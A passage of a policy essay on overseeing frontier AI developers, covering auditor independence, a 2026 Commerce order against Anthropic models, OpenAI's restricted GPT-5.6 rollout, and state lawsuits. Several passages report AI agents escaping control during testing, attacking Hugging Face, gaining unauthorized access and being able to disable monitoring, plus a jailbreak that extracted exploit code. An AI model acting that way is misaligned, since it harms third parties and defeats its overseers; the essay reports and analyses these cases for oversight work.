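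A bigger weakness of insurance is that every policy caps its payout. Suppose an audit costs $20 million and halves the risk of an accident. If a $5 billion accident has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the audit saves the insurer an average of $25 million, so the insurer pays for it. Now suppose the risk is a $500 billion catastrophe with a 0.1 percent chance each year, and the policy pays out at most $5 billion. The audit would save society an average of $250 million but the insurer only $2.5 million, so the insurer wouldn't buy it. Insurance therefore protects better against moderate, fairly frequent accidents than against the disasters that worry people most.

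Insurers may also refuse to take part. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to a Financial Times report that Tech Policy Press summarised. If no insurer would cover a leading developer, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban. A government that thought the developer indispensable would probably waive the requirement or cover the losses itself, and no insurer would have a reason to check the developer.

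Insurance seems best as an addition to an assigned auditor. The insurer would want to read the auditor's report before setting a premium, and would complain if the report turned out to be too generous.

### Rotation, consulting, later jobs and shares

Whichever design a government chooses, it also has to deal with the smaller ties that build up between an auditor and a company.

Rotation limits how much future income an auditor can lose by being strict. An auditor in its last permitted year has no later fees from that client to protect. But changing auditors more often raises the average cost of an audit. In the earlier example, where a client costs $100 to audit in the first year and $70 afterwards, the average annual cost would be $80 with a change every three years and $73 with a change every ten. New auditors also know less about the company's systems. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't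 stop false reports when plants could still choose the next auditor, so rotation adds little if the audited company still selects its auditor.

A ban on consulting stops an auditor from earning a second, more profitable income from the same client, and from judging its own advice. California's *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), for example, bars an auditor from assessing anything it materially designed, built or operated for the developer. But an auditor could still check a developer's security and sell that developer unrelated services, unless the relationship "would reasonably be expected to impair" the auditor's independence.

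California gave too little attention to auditors who later take jobs with the developers they audited. Earlier versions of AB 1405 would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit. The final version only forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could apply the day after signing a favorable report. The law does keep a 12-month wait for people who leave a developer and might then audit their own former work. But moves from auditor to developer are the greater danger, because developers pay far more than nonprofits.

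Limits on the shares auditors can own are hard to apply because many of the best evaluators used to work for a developer. Now that Anthropic has listed its shares, its former employees can usually sell them before joining an audit. Former OpenAI employees may find that much harder while the company remains private. A rule should also cover shares in competitors, because someone who owns a lot of Anthropic stock could profit from a harsh report on OpenAI.

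### What the current rules require

Three sets of rules show how far governments have gone. All of them leave the company to select its auditor.

| Rule | Who selects | Who pays | What the public sees | What follows a bad audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | The platform | The platform | The audit report and the platform's response, with redactions | The platform must respond within a month; the European Commission may investigate and fine it |
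| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | Details about the auditor; the audit report goes to the developer | No automatic penalty |
| White House Accord | The developer | Not specified, so presumably the developer | No duty to publish | A committee of the developer's board should make sure that the company fixes the problem |

The EU's **Digital Services Act** requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to buy an independent audit every year. The law has produced audits of very powerful technology companies, though it isn't about AI developers as such. An auditor can't serve the same company for more than ten years in a row, accept a fee that depends on the result, or sell the company related services in the year before or after the audit. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments,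 or negative.

The first reports came out in late 2024. Auditors found that the largest platforms, including Facebook and X, had failed to meet some of the law's requirements, even though the platforms had chosen and paid the auditors. The law probably helped by requiring the platforms to publish the results and the auditors to reach conclusions about particular duties, so that an auditor couldn't hide a fault in a vague overall judgment.

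These audits are still only moderately reassuring. Nobody repeated them independently, as researchers did in Gujarat, so nobody can tell what the auditors missed or softened. Some duties are easy to check, such as keeping a public archive of advertisements, but the duty that most resembles AI safety, assessing and reducing "systemic risks" to society, is much vaguer.

A negative opinion also carries no penalty. The platform can reject the auditor's recommendations if it explains why and describes what it will do instead. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide revenue, but it has to prove the breach for itself. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 after an investigation that began two years earlier, before the first audit reports existed.

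California Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The two laws regulate who may audit an AI system for compliance with state law, but they don't require any developer to buy an audit. From 2029, AI auditors will have to join a public register. They can also apply for further recognition as independent verification organizations. Under the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organizations may charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

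A ban on result-based fees prevents the crudest way of getting a favorable audit, but developers can still use the main one, which is to replace an auditor whose report they dislike. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, acknowledged in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess can create a conflict of interest. Under her law, reasonable payment for an audit isn't by itself a prohibited interest.

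The public will learn more about the auditors than about the developers. The state will publish auditors' registration details, and verifiers must report each year on their methods and funding. But an audit report goes to the company that ordered it. The report must describe any important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received, which outsiders would find very useful if they could read it. A developer can presumably publish a good report and keep a bad one private. Raji and colleagues give an example of selective use. The facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy under a testing method it attributed to a civil liberties group, while lawsuits were challenging how it had collected images of people's faces.

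A developer that buys an audit can benefit from it in court. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that followed a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) calls the exact meaning unclear but suggests courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favor. An earlier version of SB 813 would have gone further by giving certified developers protection from lawsuits. Removing that protection made the law safer, because developers would have put enormous pressure on whoever issued a certificate that could defeat a lawsuit worth billions.

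Legislators also removed provisions for a state commission and minimum safety standards. The software trade group BSA welcomed the removals but still opposed the bill. OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. OpenAI may really want outside checks, but an audit law is also easy to support when it doesn't require anyone to have an audit.

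Newsom soon ordered his officials to move faster. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that they must publish the criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the register by 1 December. The November panel's recommendations would make this voluntary system compulsory, but only the legislature can do that.

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on 29 September 2026. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check those controls, and a board committee to receive the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but it creates no new legal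 requirements. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the president described the approach as "self-policing".

*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the accord's auditor clause, which calls for independent assessments of whether the controls "are operating as intended". That is narrower than assessing whether a model is safe. If a company intended its controls to catch only obvious hacking, an auditor could truthfully report that they were operating as intended. The clause also allows an "auditor or evaluator", so a developer might try to count an outside organization that already studies its models, even if that organization isn't checking its controls.

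The companies set dates when they met administration officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the main ones:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for its internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for those controls.
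- By the same day, each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The companies therefore had 28 days to hire an auditor, and the standards the auditor would use weren't due until a month after that. An auditor could use the gap to influence the standards, which might improve them. But a company hiring in a hurry is likely to choose someone it already knows, and an auditor that signs a contract before seeing the standards has less chance to refuse weak ones. Useful details to look for in the first reports are the date of the contract, the standard the auditor used, and whether the company or the auditor wrote that standard.

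### How many clients an auditor needs

Few organizations can do the work, so several of the six signatories may well hire the same auditor. If all six hired the same one, paid it equal amounts, and were its only source of income, each would provide 16.7 percent of the auditor's revenue.

The international ethics code for accountants limits how much an audit firm can depend on one client. If a listed client provides more than 15 percent of the firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm must tell the people who govern the client and consider having an outside accountant review the audit before the firm signs it. If the client is still above 15 percent after five years, the firm normally has to resign. An auditor that served only the six leading signatories, and earned equal fees from each, would slightly exceed the limit with all of them.

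The table uses an invented fee of $10 million a year from each developer.

| Auditor | Developers served | Other income | Share of income from each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all six signatories | 6 | None | 16.7% |
| Specialist with two clients | 2 | None | 50% |
| Large firm with other business | 6 | $340 million | 2.5% |

The six-client auditor could bring each client's share of its income below 15 percent with about $7 million of other income, or with a seventh client of the same size. The two-client specialist would need almost $47 million from elsewhere, more than twice what the developers pay it. Equal fees are also a generous assumption. If one developer paid the six-client auditor three times as much as each of the others, that developer would provide 37.5 percent of the auditor's income.

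DeAngelo's argument about an auditor's other clients shows why a client's share of the auditor's income matters. Suppose the auditor will certainly lose the client if its report is strict. If the report is lenient, the auditor keeps the client but loses its license and all its income if the truth comes out. If it considers only money, the auditor should be strict when the chance of discovery is greater than that client's share of its income. This threshold is 16.7 percent for the shared auditor, 50 percent for the specialist, and 2.5 percent for the large firm.

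That seems to make large accounting and consulting firms the best choice. They can survive losing any one developer as a client, they have lawyers who can resist legal threats, and they already have procedures for conflicts of interest. AB 1405 lets licensed accountants meet many of its requirements by following their profession's rules.

But the 2.5 percent figure depends on the large firm losing everything. A regulator would hesitate to close a firm that audits hundreds of ordinary companies, especially since so few firms are that large. If the likely punishment is only a ban from AI work, the firm has $60 million at stake, not $400 million, and the break-even chance returns to 16.7 percent. Pressure can also come from inside the firm, because the partners who run its AI practice might get all of their income from the six developers, however much the firm earns from auditing banks.

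A large audit firm may depend on a developer for income that comes from other clients. It might receive $10 million for auditing the developer and earn $2 billion from helping banks and retailers install the developer's models. The $2 billion doesn't count toward the 15 percent limit because other clients pay it. Yet a report that scared customers away from the models could hurt the firm far more than losing the audit would. A fee limit for AI auditors should therefore include income from selling, installing or advising on the developer's products. Under that rule, a small specialist with two clients might sometimes count as less dependent than a large firm.

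One advantage of sharing an auditor is that a developer can't easily replace it if it is the only organization that customers and governments trust. Dropping it would look like an admission of fault. The six companies would also find it harder to shop around for a lenient opinion. But if the auditor were lenient or mistaken, it would miss the same problem at all six.

### Who checks the auditors

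All of these designs rely on someone noticing when an auditor does bad work. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect accounting firms. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards.

California has a weaker version. Officials can investigate complaints about a registered auditor, remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general. They can also suspend or end a verifier's special status for conflicts of interest or misleading reports. AB 1405 protects auditors' employees who report misconduct. They may be the only people who know that a manager softened a finding. But neither law requires anyone to repeat a sample of audits. Complaints are a poor substitute, because a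 developer that received a lenient report has no reason to complain and outsiders probably won't see the report.

Repeat checks should be affordable because there are so few leading developers. If inspectors rechecked one audit in five at random and always recognized a bad one, a lenient auditor would face a 20 percent chance of discovery. That is just enough to deter the auditor with six equal clients, but far too low to deter the specialist with two. With only six major audits a year, inspectors could instead repeat the most important parts of all six.

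The inspectors would need protection too. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the accounting board and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision. An AI equivalent of the board would be newer and smaller, and the companies whose auditors it disciplined might have more influence in Congress than accountants do.

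## Judge whether a government will act

Congress could abolish the inspectors who check AI auditors, so even a well-designed audit system needs a government that wants it to work. A government can also act directly, by ordering a model off the market or suing its developer. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an order that took two Anthropic models offline for 18 days. In November, California sued OpenAI.

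Governments sometimes rule against very powerful developers. Anyone relying on a government to do this also needs to know whether it would treat another developer the same way, and whether it would act before an accident or only afterwards.

### What to check

Five questions cover most of what matters:

- What can officials order now, and would a court uphold the order? A power that takes two years to use won't stop a launch planned for next month.
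- Do officials have technical staff who can test a model, and does anyone have to listen to them?
- Who can dismiss the official who decides? A president can remove a cabinet secretary who angers a favored company, but a governor can't do that to an elected attorney general.
- What does the government need from the developer? It might depend on the company for tax revenue, military software or economic growth.
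- How well do the developer's leaders get on with the people in office?

An official may need a company's software and still want to punish its chief executive. Relations can also change within months, so before an election it makes sense to assess them separately for each candidate who might win.

### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It also released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few approved cybersecurity partners. Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He required a license before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).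 It couldn't reliably check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick used export control law, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company by letter that it needs a license, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found the legal basis plausible on its face but uncertain.

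The main doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Under the rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is an export to that person's home country, but only if the company releases the technology itself. People who use Fable 5 receive answers to their questions but never see the model's weights, the billions of numbers they would need to run their own copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release. Commerce could reply that a foreign company can train a copy of a model on its answers to a huge number of questions, a technique called distillation. But people can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the rules still don't treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the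 United States as an export.

The order's scope was also odd. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users from specific countries, including Russia and China, but he restricted all foreign nationals. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", Gizmodo reported.

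The order's doubtful legal basis did not help Anthropic on the day, because Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties and a court challenge would have taken much longer than the 90 minutes Anthropic had. Another company sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later. A legally doubtful order can therefore be very effective for a few weeks, which may be long enough for officials to win concessions.

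### What evidence the government gave

As Just Security noted, the government at first published neither the order nor its reasons. The public learned the details from leaks. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) describes the concern Lutnick raised in the letter, though he didn't explain what those foreign users might do with the models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

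That evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's report is more credible because the company is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it could lose money by reporting the problem.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model before resorting to an order, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the flaws minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit.

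Anthropic's tests suggest that what Amazon had extracted wasn't dangerous in itself, but they are weaker evidence about what else the method could have extracted. A way around a model's safeguards matters more when the model could do more harm, even if nothing dangerous has been extracted so far. Anthropic says the technique didn't unlock any of the model's unusual abilities, but the company was judging its own product while trying to get it back on sale.

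The government had experts who could have judged the dispute, but their opinion doesn't seem to have decided it. Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own specialists thought well of the safeguards that its secretary had acted against. A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

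More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, sided with Anthropic and asked the administration to lift the restrictions. A letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) on 18 June also warned Lutnick that the action raised questions for the whole American AI industry.

Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about misuse and a large amount of computing power for joint research.

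Anthropic took in $11.6 billion that quarter. If the two models would have brought in 10 percent of its revenue (an invented share), taking them offline for 18 days cost it about $230 million. The threat also remained after the order ended, because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick gave no criteria for doing so and no way to appeal.

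### The request to OpenAI

On the day Mythos 5 began to return, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, whose strongest version is called Sol. The government had asked the company to start with a limited group of customers. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the group at about 20 companies, all of which the government had approved. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for a month and expected a gradual launch, but it hadn't expected that they would have to approve each customer.

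The request followed concerns at the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). OpenAI called its compliance voluntary and temporary, and said it hoped to release the model widely within weeks. Altman didn't object to long safety tests, but he wrote that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", TechCentral reported.

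Calling OpenAI's agreement "voluntary" may be misleading, because it came two weeks after the government forced a competitor's best models offline, and OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing might bring a similar letter. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to advanced models and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, but companies now had to decide how far to trust that assurance.

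### Was it risk or politics?

Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration. Earlier in 2026 it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by blacklisting it as a national security "supply chain risk". Rozenshtein calls the blacklisting legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court when Lutnick's letter arrived. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other companies' models with comparable cyber abilities. Lutnick addressed his letter lifting the controls to another Anthropic executive instead of Dario Amodei, whom the administration had criticized.

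But several facts suggest that officials were worried about the model itself. They restricted OpenAI's model too, which Axios took as a sign that Anthropic was no longer being singled out. They also lifted the controls after a technical fix, while the wider quarrel continued. The decision to send Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request also has an innocent explanation. GPT-5.6 wasn't on sale yet, and OpenAI agreed to wait. Fable 5 already had customers and, if Sacks is right, Anthropic had refused to withdraw it.

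The two models also differed. Sol appeared to lag slightly behind Mythos 5, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), but that difference is small compared with an order that carries criminal penalties.

Officials probably intervened because they feared cyberattacks. Their bad relations with Anthropic probably made them quicker to use the harshest tool they had, though nobody outside the government can prove it. The episode is poor evidence of how the government would treat Anthropic's rivals, because a single case may not show whether it is a strict overseer or was retaliating against a company it dislikes.

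A published standard would make it easier to judge whether a government will act. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, argues in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get permission. The post's disclaimer that it doesn't represent OpenAI's views suggests he may have a connection to the company. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the arrangement a "backdoor licensing regime" in comments to Fortune. Ball predicted that without a standard, the government would refuse every request for a general release. But Fable 5 returned within days, after private negotiations, and a company with political allies in office would expect to do well in such negotiations.

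Ball also doubted that the government could write a good standard soon. He said that senior officials had dismissed a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, and that its staff had reportedly been under an order to stop work for much of the crisis. He still thought the dangers were real and that the administration was right to want something done about them.

Only days before the letter came, Amodei had called for a power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favoritism. Anthropic repeated that position while its models were offline. A published standard would also help honest officials, because an official who ruled against a favored company could cite the standard when the company's friends complained.

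The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, may provide a fairer comparison. One of its officials confirmed to Reuters in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers together. If it publishes what it asked each company, outsiders could see whether it asked them all the same questions. But an inquiry is only a request for facts, and it may end without a ruling.

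### California and Delaware

In 2025, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring, which gave them a chance to stop it. They let it go ahead on conditions, including the safety committee's power to halt a release. At that point, no AI model was known to have escaped from OpenAI and attacked another company, so many voters would have found the danger they were bargaining over hard to imagine.

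California and Delaware both became tougher after the attack on Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and sued on 16 November. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware's Department of Justice had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena by early November. A subpoena burdens a company much less than a lawsuit, but Delaware's action suggests that the change wasn't specific to Bonta.

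In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta brought two claims against OpenAI. He alleges that the company engaged in unfair competition by telling the public that it tested models under strict control while knowing that its safeguards were inadequate. He also alleges a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers a community or a considerable number of people. Both claims rest on old, general laws, so Bonta could sue without a new AI statute or a claim that OpenAI had broken its 2025 agreement.

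Bonta wrote that OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiry. He says it responded to his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

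He wants the court to order safer practices and to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The defendants are OpenAI's nonprofit and its company, so if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both, the two would owe $400,000, or about five minutes of the company's revenue. If the court instead counted one violation for each misled customer, and there were a million of them (an invented number), they would owe $5 billion. An order to change OpenAI's testing could matter more than either sum, because it could slow the work that its future revenue depends on.

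OpenAI replied that Bonta seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the major AI developers had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

The complaint that OpenAI was singled out has some basis. Anthropic had also disclosed unauthorized access by its models, and Bonta said in September that he was examining both companies, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. He may have started with OpenAI because its incident was larger. OpenAI's openness may also have made the company easier to sue. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta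 cited OpenAI's disclosure that its agents could disable monitoring, along with its research on how hard capable models are to supervise. If disclosures only bring lawsuits, other developers may disclose less. An attorney general could reduce that risk by asking for lighter penalties when a company reports an incident promptly and in full.

Bonta acted against OpenAI even though, as the Los Angeles Times noted, AI investment had helped move California's budget from deficit to surplus. As attorney general, he doesn't write the budget. If OpenAI moved jobs elsewhere, the governor and legislators would have to make up the lost revenue, while Bonta could still campaign on having stood up to the company. He also answers to voters, not the governor, so the state's dependence on AI money puts little pressure on him.

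The fight may also have been popular. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that demanded answers after the attack. They told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until the company could show that it had control, according to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026). Alabama began its own investigation in August. When many officials act together, a developer can't easily retaliate against one of them, for instance by moving an office across a state line.

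Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, alleging that they had hidden the risks of ChatGPT and ignored safety warnings (Associated Press, 2026). On 14 October eight more attorneys general filed suits in their own states over risks to children and other vulnerable users, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). But all nine suits concern a product that millions of people were already using. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes Bonta's suit as the first by a state specifically over the cyberattacks, and he filed it four months after the main attack.

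### Britain's testers and the White House

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, usually before their release. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch, but by September it was losing access.

Anthropic didn't give the institute Mythos 5.1 before launching the model on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-launch tests. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had given no organization outside the United States access to the model. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two smaller GPT-6 models. According to ITPro's summary of a Politico report, unnamed sources said the White House had asked both companies not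 to share these models with the institute until American officials had tested them. Neither company confirmed the report to ITPro.

A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with de Zoete's statement that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release earlier that month, unless American officials had finished with Astra first. The policy may have been newer or less strict than the official suggested.

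If the report is right, the White House asked for a delay, not a permanent ban. But a tester who has to wait until after the launch can't influence whether it happens. The institute would be in the same position as an ordinary customer, though it might know better what to look for.

The institute looks strong by most of the earlier checks. It has expert staff, taxpayers fund it, and no AI developer can dismiss its director. Its weakness is that it relies on companies to give it access. Those companies have more to fear from the US government than from the British one, so the institute's access depends on a government that British voters can't remove.

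Britain could pass a law requiring access to any model sold in the country. A developer caught between a British law and an American request might launch late in Britain, or not at all. That would hurt British businesses more if they had no good alternative. The law would work much better if several countries passed it together, because a developer would lose more customers by refusing.

### The European Union's powers

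The European Commission has stronger formal powers over AI developers than any of these officials. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's obligations on companies that supply general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3 percent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion.

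By December the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how it will use them. Its case against X took two years from opening to fine, and at that pace an investigation opened in August 2026 would end in the summer of 2028. The Commission also doesn't have to announce every request for information, so it may have sent more than the public knows about.

The European Commission came under pressure from the US government after it fined X in December 2025. Less than two weeks later, the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies. Later that month, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law behind the fine, from entering the United States. An American developer facing a European penalty might expect similar help, though Anthropic could count on it much less than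 a company on good terms with the president.

Trade threats differ from the retaliation an auditor fears because the cost would fall mostly on European exporters that have nothing to do with AI. Those exporters would complain to their own governments, which could then press the Commission to settle. Ministers worried about car exports might demand that a Brussels official drop a case, even if the official has a secure job and public funding. Fixed deadlines for each stage of an investigation would help, because it is easier to delay a case quietly than to drop it openly.

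### What the cases suggest

| Case | Legal power | Who controls the official | The developer's hold on the government | What happened | Before or after a public incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Anthropic, June 2026 | Immediate, but legally doubtful | The president | A leading American developer, on bad terms with the administration | Two models offline for 18 days | Before any known harm |
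| US and OpenAI, June 2026 | A request, with the Anthropic order as a warning | The president | A leading American developer, on better terms | Launch limited to about 20 companies | Before any known harm |
| California and OpenAI, 2025 | Could oppose the restructuring | Voters | Investment and tax revenue | Approval with conditions | Before |
| California and OpenAI, November 2026 | A lawsuit under general state laws | Voters | The same, and larger | Suit filed; no ruling | After |
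| Delaware and OpenAI, 2025 and 2026 | Review of the restructuring, then a subpoena | Voters | The company is incorporated there | Conditions, then an investigation | Before, then after |
| UK AI Security Institute, September 2026 | None over access | British ministers | Controls access to its own models | Reported exclusion from early tests | No incident prompted it |
| European Commission, from August 2026 | Fines and withdrawal | The EU's governments and parliament | European firms use American models; trade threats | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |

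Market power didn't protect either company. Lutnick's order interrupted a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and Bonta sued a company that his state had worked to keep. Political standing fits better, since the developer that had quarreled with the administration received an order and the one on better terms received a request. But with only one company of each kind, assigning the harsher treatment at random would produce the same result half the time.

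More surprisingly, state officials who had to justify themselves in court moved against OpenAI's testing only after the attack had made the danger obvious. The White House and the Commerce Department acted before any known harm, as safety oversight should, but relied on unpublished criteria and private talks. Ideally, an oversight body could act as early as Lutnick did and would still have to explain itself as Bonta does. One way to achieve this is a law that allows a short emergency halt, perhaps for two weeks, and then requires officials to publish their evidence and persuade a judge to extend it.

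Between California's approval in 2025 and its lawsuit in 2026, there was an attack, other states began investigating, the public grew more worried, and OpenAI became richer. Bonta might have sued because of any of these changes, not just the attack, which is the most obvious. The American cases also overlap too much to count separately, since the order to Anthropic probably affected how OpenAI answered the request two weeks later.

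Nobody can list the occasions when an official considered acting against a developer and decided not to. If a governor's aide talks an agency out of an investigation, there is no lawsuit for reporters to find. The most informative case would be one where a government stopped a developer it liked and needed, over a danger the public hadn't yet seen. The limits on GPT-5.6 come closest, but OpenAI agreed to them and expected them to last only weeks.

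## Read the body's record

When an official quietly decides not to investigate a developer, outsiders have nothing to find. They can see that a release committee has never blocked a model, but that record is hard to interpret. The developer may have fixed or withdrawn its worst models because it expected a refusal, the committee may be unwilling to refuse anything, or it may have refused in private. OpenAI's committee similarly kept its two requests for delay confidential until its chair testified in court.

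### How much a clean record proves

The two calculations here are illustrations with invented inputs. Suppose a committee has made 12 independent decisions and blocked nothing. If it blocks each model with probability b, the chance of 12 approvals in a row is

**(1 − b)¹²**

That chance drops to 5 percent when b is about 22 percent, so at 95 percent confidence the record is compatible with any block rate up to about that level. Lowering that limit to 5 percent would take 59 decisions without a block, or nearly ten years at six major models a year. Real decisions are also rarely independent. The same few people often judge successive versions of the same model, so an outsider may learn no more from 12 approvals than from three or four.

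The other calculation estimates the probability that the body is willing to block at all. It starts with even odds and assumes that a willing body blocks one hard case in five. A willing body would then pass ten hard cases in a row with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, while an unwilling body would always pass them. After ten hard cases without a block, the probability that the body is willing is therefore 0.107 ÷ (0.107 + 1), or about 10 percent.

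If only half of all blocks become public, a willing body has a 10 percent chance of a visible block in each case. About 35 percent of the time, it would have no visible blocks in ten cases, so seeing none lowers the probability that the body is willing only to about 26 percent. The table shows two more variations.

| Assumption about the ten cases | Chance that a willing body shows no block | Chance that the body is willing |
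|---|---|---|
| All hard, every block public | 11% | 10% |
| All hard, half of blocks public | 35% | 26% |
| Only two hard, every block public | 64% | 39% |
| The developer withdraws every hard case first | 100% | 50% |

Ten clean cases seem to be stronger evidence here than 12 were before because this calculation assumes much more, namely that the cases were hard and that a willing body would block a fifth of them. Assessors should therefore spend most of their effort finding out which cases were hard. A case is hard if the evidence gave a serious reason to refuse and a refusal would have harmed the developer's interests. Outsiders can sometimes identify a hard case afterwards, when a released model causes harm that its safety report had described as possible.

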